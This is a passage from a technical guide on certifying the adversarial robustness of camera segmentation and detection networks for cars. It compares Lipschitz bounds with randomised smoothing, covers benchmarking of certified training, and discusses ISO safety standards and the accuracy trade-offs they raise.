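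The budget is also extremely small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the image has 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3.1 million of them. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.1 changes each value by

0.1 / √3,145,728 = 0.000056

or about 0.014 of one grey level out of 255. An attacker could instead change 650 of the 3.1 million values by one full grey level each. Brightening the whole image by a single grey level has an ℓ2 size of 7.0, or 70 times the budget. These certificates therefore say nothing about ordinary brightness changes or about the independent noise of 1/255 per pixel used in many of the earlier experiments.

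### Comparison with randomised smoothing

The main competitor at this resolution is randomised smoothing, the method of voting over noisy copies described earlier. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a true share p of the votes, the label is safe within a radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The network itself can be of any kind. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is a Lipschitz limit too, with a constant of 1/σ once Φ⁻¹ has rescaled the vote shares. Averaging over noise enforces the limit instead of the weights.

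Massena and colleagues compared their certifying network with an unconstrained DeepLabV3 trained with noise, to which they applied the smoothing method of Fischer and colleagues. A pixel counts as wrong if smoothing abstains on it.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Passes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 81.80% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.3 | 53.48% | 60 | 59.8 s |
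| 0.1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 83.13% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.34% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, σ = 0.4 | 38.91% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 84.84% | 120 | 63.3 s |

The smoothing figures cover only 100 images, and the Lipschitz ones cover the whole test set.

The number of passes has a sharp effect because a false unanimous vote becomes much less likely as copies are added. At σ = 0.2, a radius of 0.17 requires a vote share above 80%. If the true share were exactly 80%, 60 copies would still all agree about two times in a million. Certifying a million pixels together with 99.9% confidence allows each pixel an error probability of only about one in a billion. With 60 copies, the method therefore had to use stronger noise, which ruined the accuracy. With 120 copies, the chance of a false unanimous vote falls to about three in a trillion, which is within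 the limit.

The 600-fold difference in speed probably overstates the Lipschitz method's inherent advantage. Going from 60 to 120 passes added only 3 seconds, so most of the minute must go on something other than running the network. Fischer and colleagues found that the per-pixel statistical tests alone took about 30 seconds in their own experiments, using code they had not optimised for speed. Even if the tests were instant, 80 passes would take about 4 seconds, still 40 times as long as the Lipschitz method and too slow for driving.

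Smoothing's higher certified accuracy seems to come from using an unconstrained network rather than from a tighter bound. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network on the pet photographs, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to do better. Smoothing is therefore a reasonable choice for labelling recorded images offline, but not for a vehicle that needs a guarantee for each frame.

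A newer paper, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026), shapes the noise to follow the differences between an image and its 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset. On a network that segments faces, with no retraining, ordinary smoothing certified 90.46% of pixels at σ = 0.1 but only 26.87% at σ = 0.5. The new method certified 84.27% at σ = 0.5. The two figures at σ = 0.5 aren't directly comparable, because the new certificate covers only changes along the directions in which the neighbours differ. It also assumes that the noise stays fixed when the image changes, but a deployed system that received an altered image would look up new neighbours and use different noise.

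### The "person" class

Because rare classes barely affect pixel accuracy, an attacker could spend the whole budget on erasing pedestrians without lowering it much.

Massena and colleagues therefore also bound the IoU of a single class. An attacker can lower it by removing correct person pixels or by adding false ones. Their method sorts both kinds by cost, tries every way of dividing the budget between them, and keeps the lowest IoU. This takes 8 milliseconds per image. The results for people on Cityscapes are:

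| ℓ2 budget | Guaranteed IoU |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% |
| 0.075 | 6.49% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% |

At a budget of 0.1, 81.80% of all pixels are certified, but there is almost no guarantee for people, which matters a great deal for a vehicle.

These figures are lower bounds, and no attack has been shown to reach them. The bound allows for any change in the scores within the budget. But 19 scores at each of about a million pixels make about 20 million outputs, all computed from 3.1 million inputs, so most combinations of score changes can't occur. In the earlier two-pixel example, an alteration that lowered one margin always raised the other, yet a bound of this kind could count both pixels as lost. Massena and colleagues suggest using receptive fields to rule out some impossible combinations. The constant L also limits the network's sensitivity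 across all images, and the network may be much less sensitive around a particular one.

To measure the gap, they ran three attacks on 500 of the pet photographs and kept the most damaging result for each. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy was small at small budgets and grew with the budget. Some of it may be due to weak attacks. If the pattern holds for people on Cityscapes, the fall to 31.76% at 0.01 is more likely to reflect a real weakness than the fall to 3.83% at 0.1. Without attacks on Cityscapes itself, we know only that the true worst-case IoU at 0.1 lies between 3.83% and 47.37%.

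### A detector that resists attacks but proves nothing

The LipSSD detector applies the same construction to an SSD with VGG16, an older convolutional backbone. It uses orthogonal convolutions, GroupSort and root-of-squares pooling. One max-pooling layer, with a Lipschitz constant of 3, remains because its windows overlap. Of the two prediction heads, only the one for classes is constrained, because it is still an open question how well Lipschitz networks can perform regression. The SLipSSD variant multiplies the convolutions' outputs by a scaling factor, which improves accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant.

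*LipSSD* reports mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on clean images and under several ℓ2 attacks. The Pascal VOC test uses 300-by-300 images and perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3, or about 1.5 grey levels per value if spread evenly. The tests on KITTI (a driving dataset with cars, cyclists and pedestrians) and LARD (a runway dataset) use 1,024-by-1,024 images and a limit of 1, or about 0.14 of a grey level per value.

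| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | Attack to hide objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 7.4% | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| | LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8% | 22.9% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 53.8% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| | LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| LARD | SSD | 95.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 16.0% |
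| | SLipSSD | 95.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 24.4% |
| | LipSSD | 94.8% | 22.4% | 20.3% | 47.7% |

LipSSD's results are most encouraging on KITTI, where it loses 3 points of precision on clean images and keeps at least 65.3% under every attack tested. On LARD it loses almost nothing on clean images, but the attack on boxes still reduces its precision to 20.3%. On the 20 classes of Pascal VOC it loses 22 points before any attack. A Lipschitz version of FCOS, an anchor-free detector, behaves similarly on KITTI. Its precision is 74.7% on clean images, compared with 78.7% for the standard version, and 70.7% under the attack on boxes, compared with 36.9%.

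Adversarial training is a stronger defence than SLipSSD's constraints alone. On Pascal VOC at an attack budget of 5, an adversarially trained SSD had a precision of 64.1% on clean images and 15.1% to 38.4% under the six attacks tested. SLipSSD had 65.1% on clean images but only 0.7% to 13.6% under attack. Combining the two gave 61.2% on clean images. The combination was slightly worse than adversarial training alone against the two attacks used in training, but 1.6 to 15.3 points better against the other four. Lipschitz layers therefore look most useful against attacks that the engineer did not anticipate.

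None of these figures is a certificate, and *LipSSD* states that its network is not a certified detector. The box head is unconstrained, so a tiny change in the image could in principle move a box any distance, and the method does not bound the effect of non-maximum suppression.

A certifying version would at least need a constrained box head. If all the raw box outputs together had a Lipschitz constant of 1, a perturbation budget of 0.1 could change the output that sets a box's width by at most 0.1. With YOLOv2's exponential decoding, the width would change by at most about 10.5%. The IoU bounds described earlier could turn such limits into a guarantee. Nobody appears to have built such a detector, and a box head this insensitive might place boxes poorly.

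The certified alternatives have other limitations. Median-based randomised smoothing guarantees both boxes and classes within an ℓ2 bound, but *LipSSD* reports that it needs 2,000 passes per detection. *LipSSD* also confirms that Nirala and Sarkar both trained and certified their runway detector with IBP, on 128-by-128 crops.

### Errors in the constant

The radius in a Lipschitz certificate is the margin divided by L, so the certificate is only as reliable as the value of L. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches that value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and every radius is too large. An underestimate of 1% per layer over 50 layers would inflate the radii by about 65%. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above, such as Gram iteration.

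The tutorial describes such errors in a well-known certifier, where a formal check found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded far more often than the certificate allowed. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic can also invalidate a constant that is correct in exact arithmetic. After training, an engineer should recompute L from the stored weights with a method that can't underestimate it, and then attack the network within the certified radii, because one successful attack on a pixel within that pixel's certified radius proves the certificate wrong.

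## Measuring what the training gained

A certified network usually differs from the ordinary network it would replace in both its layers and its training, and the verifier may also have had more time. Any of these could explain a higher number of proofs. To find out which does, an engineer has to train several networks and run the same tests on each.

### A test procedure

1. Train an ordinary network with the architecture the engineer would choose if verification didn't matter. Then train three networks with the verifiable architecture, using ordinary, adversarial and certified training.
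2. Tune each network on a validation set and leave the test images untouched until the end.
3. Attack every network on the same randomly chosen test cases, with the same attacks and number of steps.
4. Run one sound verifier on those cases, with the same hardware and time limit for every network.
5. Report how many cases were proved, refuted and timed out for each network, with the running times.

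The two ordinarily trained networks show how much accuracy is lost to the architecture and how much to the training. In the ImageNet patch experiments described earlier, the defended BagNet-33 was 9.3 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50, but 7.1 of those points came from the smaller receptive field rather than the defence.

The gain in proofs from training also needs to be separated from the gain from other changes to the network. In the runway tests by Brückner and colleagues, replacing max pooling with average pooling raised the number of proofs from 15 out of 50 to 50 out of 50 at a brightness ε of 0.3, without any certified training. An engineer who had changed the pooling and the training together might have attributed the whole gain to the training.

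Comparison with an adversarially trained network separates the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the accuracy lost by making that robustness provable. With one seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, *CTBENCH* reports a clean accuracy of 91.27% after ordinary training, 88.67% after adversarial training and 78.82% after certified training with MTL-IBP. Resistance to attacks therefore lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and making that resistance provable lowers it by another 9.9. (All values of ε for classifiers in this section are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixels from 0 to 1.)

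Testing a detector requires several kinds of attack. *LipSSD* uses 40 steps for attacks on the class and box losses and 50 for attacks that hide, invent or relabel objects, enough for each to use its full budget. It reports precision separately for each attack. In a comparison with proofs, an object should count as surviving only if it survives every attack, because a proof covers them all.

### Checking the verifier

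An unsound verifier can inflate the results by reporting incorrect proofs. The verification competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, a high rank doesn't guarantee that a verifier's code is correct. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second in 2026.

An engineer should also check what "proved" means in a tool's output. According to Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox can report "proved" when a search of sampled inputs finds no violation, and its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. One simple test is to include some cases that an attack has already broken, because a tool that "proves" one of them has a bug. About 18% of the cases in the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark are of this kind.

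Counterexamples need checking too, because rounding can create or remove a violation very close to the threshold. The 2026 competition reran each one in a fixed software environment. It required the altered image to lie exactly within the perturbation set, and it put outputs that violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. For a vehicle, it makes sense to rerun counterexamples in the software that the vehicle will use.

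The test cases should be a random sample, which competition benchmarks often are not. For example, the vision-transformer benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team proposed leaves out images that an attack could make the network misclassify and images that simple bounds could verify. The share of images verified on such a benchmark is therefore not a certified accuracy.

### Why the number of proofs rises

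Suppose an engineer tests a detector on 100 objects and reports that the number of proofs rose from 30 to 40. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen.

| | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Proved | Unresolved | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 100 s |
| More robust network | 90 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 100 s |
| Network with tighter bounds | 90 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 100 s |
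| Original network, more time | 90 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 1,000 s |

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy consists of the unresolved cases. Greater robustness raises both accuracies and leaves the gap at 40. Tighter bounds and longer time limits narrow it to 30 without changing the accuracy under attack. Running both networks with the same time limit separates these two causes, because the original network drops back to 30 proofs when the limit is 100 seconds.

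A weak attack makes the gap too wide, so any counterexample the verifier finds should also count against the accuracy under attack. A better verifier has the same effect as a longer time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same simplified YOLOv2 as the 2026 report, so a change in the number of proofs for that network between those years would reflect progress in the tools, not in training.

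*CTBENCH* provides real figures for this kind of analysis. Its developers put the main certified training methods into one library, tuned each by grid search, and verified the networks with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound tool, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified by branch and bound | Certified by CROWN-IBP bounds | Certified by IBP bounds |
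|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 54.57% | 54.22% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 54.86% | 49.92% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 44.79% | 12.12% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 50.14% | 28.22% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 30.92% | 0.72% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 23.31% | 0.62% |

With branch and bound, MTL-IBP certifies 8.4 points more than IBP because it is more accurate under attack. Most of that improvement comes from classifying more clean images correctly. Of the images each network gets right, 83% stay correctly classified under attack with IBP and 86% with MTL-IBP. Tighter bounds don't explain the gain, since the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 3.3 points for MTL-IBP and 0.1 for IBP.

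The adversarially trained network has a higher accuracy under attack (72.41%) than the MTL-IBP network, but the verifier did not prove robustness for any of the ten images tried. The MTL-IBP network's only advantage over it is that it is easier to verify.

The last column matters most for segmentation. If only interval bounds are feasible at full resolution, MTL-IBP's 64.41% is irrelevant and plain IBP training performs far better. The choice between two strong branch-and-bound tools matters much less. On one CIFAR-10 network at this ε, MN-BaB and a similar tool, OVAL, gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 images.

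Networks should also be tested on the same images, because some images are much harder to certify than others. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 4,311 were certified for all six networks in the table and 2,350 for none. *CTBENCH* calculates that these numbers would have been about 507 and 35 if the networks had failed independently. If each network were tested on a separate random sample, one could appear better just because its images were easier.

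### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Papers on certified training usually report one clean accuracy and one certified accuracy for each method, although every method has settings that trade one for the other. Kaulen and colleagues compare each method's whole trade-off curve, or Pareto front. A setting is on the front if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the same kind of seven-layer network that *CTBENCH* uses. An automated search used the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings, including the learning rate, the training ε, how gradually ε rises and the weights in the loss. Each method had 300 trials per benchmark. To save time, the search ranked the trials by their certified accuracy using bounds alone. They then ran α,β-CROWN on settings from the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds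 per image.

The table gives the two ends of each curve, with clean accuracy listed before certified accuracy. For comparison, *CTBENCH* reports that ordinary training gives clean accuracies of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Setting with highest clean accuracy | Setting with highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
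| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
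| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

A curve of clean against certified accuracy can show a good compromise that its two ends alone would not. At ε = 2/255, an intermediate setting of SABR has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. Moving to this setting from the end with the highest clean accuracy lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 4.1. Continuing to the other end lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4.

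The older methods had been under-tuned. At ε = 2/255, *CTBENCH* had reported 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, and the new search raised these to 76.33% and 60.94%. This is partly because later work on IBP and CROWN-IBP had stopped shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, a step Kaulen and colleagues found crucial.

*CTBENCH* had already found the same problem in earlier papers. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, published results suggested that IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best recent method. With equal tuning, the difference fell to 2.48%.

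Tuning can matter as much as a new training method. On Tiny ImageNet, at almost the same clean accuracy, the retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of images, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT, the newer teacher-based method of Melis and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT leads by 65.08% to 64.61%, a gap smaller than the half a point that Kaulen and colleagues treat as a meaningful difference between training runs.

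Progress at the larger ε has almost stopped. In 2021, Shi and colleagues certified 34.97% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 with IBP. The best result in the table is 35.74%, and AD-CERT reaches 35.84%. Better verifiers can't help much, because the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is below 0.8 points for every certified method that *CTBENCH* tested at this ε. The networks have to become more robust. SortNet, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction and no ReLUs, does better. Melis and colleagues list it at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, so the stall may be specific to IBP-based training of ReLU networks.

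### Tuning on the test images

All the figures in the trade-off table are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual in this field. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, holding out a fifth of the training images as a validation set and tuning on that instead. Every curve at ε = 2/255 got worse, as did almost every curve at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. Some of the drop could come from having less training data, if the final networks also trained without the held-out fifth.

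This mistake is easy to repeat with driving data because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. An engineer should assign whole drives, not single frames, to the training, validation and test sets.

Luck in a single training run can also distort a curve. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their chosen settings with three random seeds, some settings on the front turned out worse than others on both measures. It's worth retraining the few settings that might go into the vehicle before choosing between them.

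### How long to run the verifier

A short verification time limit is enough to find the best settings. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and recovered essentially the same settings on the curves. At ε = 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of six to seven. On Tiny ImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the total time.

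Certified accuracy still rises with a longer time limit, so the final report needs a fixed limit. An engineer can compare settings at 100 seconds, then test the chosen network and its baselines with the same longer limit.

Skipping branch and bound altogether is riskier, because bounds alone are a poor guide to networks that depend on it for most of their proofs. Across all the benchmarks, the ranking by bounds alone had an average correlation of 0.76 with the ranking after full verification, where 1 is perfect agreement. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33, although this comes from just 10 settings.

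The search for settings also takes a lot of computing time. On one H100 processor, it took 227 hours for SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 1,495 hours on Tiny ImageNet. When computing time is short, Kaulen and colleagues advise shortening the verifier's time limit before reducing the number of trials.

### A trade-off curve for detection and segmentation

All these curves describe classifiers for images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels under independent pixel noise. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or kinds of perturbation. The same method of comparison works for detection and segmentation networks, but each network needs more than one curve.

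An overall average can hide a failure on the objects that matter most. Suppose a detector certifies 765 of 900 cars and 35 of 100 pedestrians. It certifies 80% of all objects but only 35% of pedestrians. Each class therefore needs its own curve. The objects in each class also need to be grouped by height in pixels, with a curve for each group, because small boxes tolerate much less movement than large ones.

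For a detector, the horizontal axis could show the share of labelled objects that it finds on clean images with the right class and a sufficient IoU. The vertical axis would show the share that a verifier proves it finds, by the same criteria, under every perturbation in the set. Both shares should count missed objects as failures, unlike the runway results, which covered only images the detectors handled correctly. A separate curve should show how often the verifier can rule out false boxes, since a detector could score well on the main curve by reporting objects everywhere.

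For segmentation, each curve could plot a class's clean IoU against its guaranteed IoU. Large objects carry more weight in pixel counts, even within a class, so a further curve by object size is useful. It could show, for example, the share of pedestrians for whom at least half the pixels provably keep the correct label.

Changes in lighting also need their own curves. On corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* found that certified training generally helped with blur and noise but made networks less resilient to changes in brightness and contrast than ordinary training did. So a network could lose little accuracy in daylight but much more at dusk.

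Splitting the results into more groups requires more test objects. With 400 independent objects and a certified share of 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Having 400 objects for each combination of four classes and three size bands would require 4,800 objects, which could take up to 133 hours per network at 100 seconds each. Objects in the same image aren't fully independent, so the number needed should be higher. An engineer could use a small validation sample to narrow the search to three or four settings, then verify only those on the full test set.

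## Deciding whether the accuracy loss is acceptable in a road vehicle

A trade-off curve shows how much clean accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be verifiable. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often the car will encounter the perturbations that the proofs cover, and on what happens when the detector misses someone. Safety standards leave most of this judgement to the carmaker.

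### What the standards ask for

Three ISO documents matter most for a camera network in a production car. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one, such as when a detector works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI. None of the three appears to require a formal proof.

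ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by risk, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and calls for more rigorous development at the higher levels. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the software part of the 2011 edition lists formal verification as one of eight ways to check a software unit, along with inspection and static code analysis. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that, depending on the ASIL, the standard highly recommends a listed method, recommends it, or makes no recommendation for or against it.

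The standard is stricter about ordinary test failures. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* concludes that every test-set failure is serious at any ASIL and needs careful assessment. If a detector misses 4% of 10,000 test pedestrians instead of 2%, the engineer has 400 failures to assess instead of 200.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed requirements for the network. Its final draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), explains that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for that. The document focuses instead on a project-specific assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptably low. It also requires an analysis of how AI errors lead to hazards, as *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026) points out, and a robustness proof can't replace that analysis.

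Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example with a stop-sign detector that must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Hawkins combines this with limits on false detections and position errors into one requirement, an mAP of at least 0.90, which must also hold in rain, fog, glare and poor light. For fog, the example uses DeepCert, a method that provides both test and formal evidence, and the detector meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. A proof can therefore count as evidence, but Hawkins doesn't separate the proved part of the result from the tested part, and DeepCert was designed for image classifiers.

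If the accuracy target is fixed, a verifiable network only has to meet it, even if other networks are more accurate. But the target is hard to set. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask the driver to take over.

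The standards are changing, but no new requirement had taken effect by early December 2026. On 7 October, ISO registered the first two parts of a full standard to follow ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements, and later parts can add more detailed ones for machine learning. The third edition of ISO 26262 was a working draft in March, according to the project page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that this edition would adapt the software part to machine learning and appear no earlier than 2027.

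### A break-even calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. An ordinary detector misses 2% of pedestrians on clean frames and 10% on perturbed ones. A verifiable detector misses 4% on clean frames and, according to its proofs, at most 6% on perturbed ones. If a share q of the frames is perturbed, the overall miss rates are

ordinary: 2% · (1 − q) + 10% · q = 2% + 8% · q

verifiable, at most: 4% · (1 − q) + 6% · q = 4% + 2% · q

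If the verifiable detector misses as many pedestrians as its bound allows, the two detectors miss the same number overall at q = 1/3. The verifiable detector then misses fewer only when more than a third of the frames are perturbed.

| Share of frames perturbed | Ordinary detector misses | Verifiable detector misses at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 33.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
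| 50% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

More generally, the break-even share is

c / (c + g)

where c is the number of percentage points by which misses rise on clean frames and g the number by which they fall on perturbed ones. Here c is 2 and g is 4.

The result depends heavily on g, which is easy to misjudge. The verifiable detector's 6% is a worst case. If it misses only 4% on perturbed frames, the break-even share falls to a quarter. The ordinary detector's 10% may be a worst case too, if it comes from an attack that searches for the most damaging change. If everyday haze and glare raise that detector's miss rate to only 5%, the break-even share rises to two-thirds, even with the verifiable detector at 4%. An engineer should therefore measure both detectors on real perturbed frames as well as computing the bound.

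The 6% also applies only to the pedestrians in the test set. Each proof covers every allowed perturbation of one frame, but the share of frames with a proof is an estimate from a sample. With 1,000 independent pedestrians, that estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### What the average hides

Some misses do more harm than others. Suppose a miss on a perturbed frame is three times as harmful as one on a clean frame, because glare and darkness also make it harder for a human driver to step in. The break-even share then falls from a third to 2 / (2 + 3 · 4), or one-seventh. The break-even share would rise if the extra misses on clean frames mostly involved people directly in front of the car.

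A car also rarely depends on a single frame. Hawkins notes that each stop sign appears in many frames, so designers can specify how many detections the car needs to respond safely. Suppose danger arises only when the detector misses a pedestrian in five frames in a row. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres in that time. If misses were independent, the chance of five in a row on clean frames would be 0.02⁵, or 3 in a billion, for the ordinary detector. The chance for the verifiable detector would be 32 times as high, at 0.04⁵, or 1 in 10 million.

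Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame tends to miss them in the next. If the ordinary detector never sees 2% of pedestrians and always sees the rest, its miss rate per frame is 2%, and so is the chance of five misses in a row. The engineer can therefore infer little about dangerous runs of misses from the per-frame rate, and has to count them on video. Low sun or dirt on the lens can perturb every frame for minutes, so the verifiable detector may have fewer long runs even if it misses more pedestrians on average.

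Other sensors can change the break-even share a lot. Suppose a lidar (a laser scanner) finds 90% of the pedestrians that the camera misses in clear weather, but only half of them in rain. The 2 extra points of misses on clean frames then drop to 0.2, and the 4 points saved on perturbed frames drop to 2. The break-even share falls to 0.2 / 2.2, or 9%.

The accuracy loss may also be concentrated among distant pedestrians, whose small boxes are the hardest to certify. If 80% of pedestrians are near and 20% are far away, the ordinary detector could average a 2% miss rate by missing 1% of the near ones and 6% of the distant ones. The verifiable detector could miss the same 1% of near pedestrians but 16% of distant ones, which averages 4%. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car stops within 28 metres from 50 km/h and 83 metres from 100 km/h. Missing distant pedestrians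 for a moment may therefore do no harm in town but could be dangerous on faster roads.

### Arguments for accepting the loss

The main advantage of a proof is that it covers the conditions between the tests. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They rendered each view in clear weather and again in fog, at night or in low sun, and computed how far the steering could drift across every blend of the clear and degraded images. One network passed on the rendered images, but its worst case was at an intermediate strength of degradation.

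On one of the two roads, the calculation covered 133 camera positions and took minutes on one graphics processor. Ghalan and colleagues compute their bounds frame by frame, so an equivalent test of ten strengths at each position would need only 1,330 images. Their figure of 10¹³³ combinations therefore overstates the calculation's advantage. The test would still miss strengths between those ten, but the researchers describe their evidence of failures between test cases as preliminary.

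Road testing has much larger gaps. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about 6.6 billion test kilometres to show that an automated car has fewer fatal accidents on roads that average one per 662 million kilometres.

Later stages of the driving system can also rely on a bound. Ghalan and colleagues convert a steering error Δδ into a sideways distance with

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

where v is the car's speed, L its wheelbase and T the time for which the error lasts. Their car travels at 20 mph and has 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane, so by their calculation it can absorb a lasting steering error of 0.84 degrees. If the proved bound is smaller than that, the car should stay in its lane. The weakest part of the argument is T, which they fitted to simulated driving on one road and then reused on the other. A planner could use a bound on a pedestrian's box in a similar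 way, by leaving enough extra space for the largest possible position error.

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the larger system if a network meets its requirements in only part of its input space. A proof also helps them do this. If it covers brightness changes up to a stated ε, it gives that team a precise limit to design around, although only for the images tested.

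### Arguments against accepting it

The less accurate detector will certainly miss more objects on clean frames, and its benefit depends on perturbations that may be rare. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* explains why known failures matter so much under ISO 26262. Engineers can't eliminate random hardware failures, so a very low rate is acceptable, but they can in principle fix every software error on a known input. A carmaker that chooses the less accurate detector therefore accepts additional known failures in exchange for protection against possible perturbations.

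The perturbations covered by a proof may also differ from those on the road. Ghalan and colleagues argue that a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. They also tried a standard fog formula, which reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in the road area, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Their blended images have a similar weakness, since an equal mix of a day image and a night image is not a picture of dusk.

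Another option is a statistical guarantee, which needs no retraining and so leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Hashemi and colleagues tested a 66-million-parameter street-scene segmentation network on images of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. With 921 random perturbations of an image and about three and a half minutes of computation, they obtained bounds that hold for at least 99% of such perturbations, with 99.7% confidence. The remaining 1% could include the perturbation an attacker would choose. This matters less for weather and sensor noise, which aren't chosen to make the network fail, provided that the random perturbations resemble the real ones.

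Plain testing also measures average performance efficiently. If a detector finds all of 3,000 independently sampled pedestrians, its miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* proposes statistical methods that largely don't depend on the technology inside the component. Standards bodies are also working on such methods, including in BSI's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, published in February 2026.

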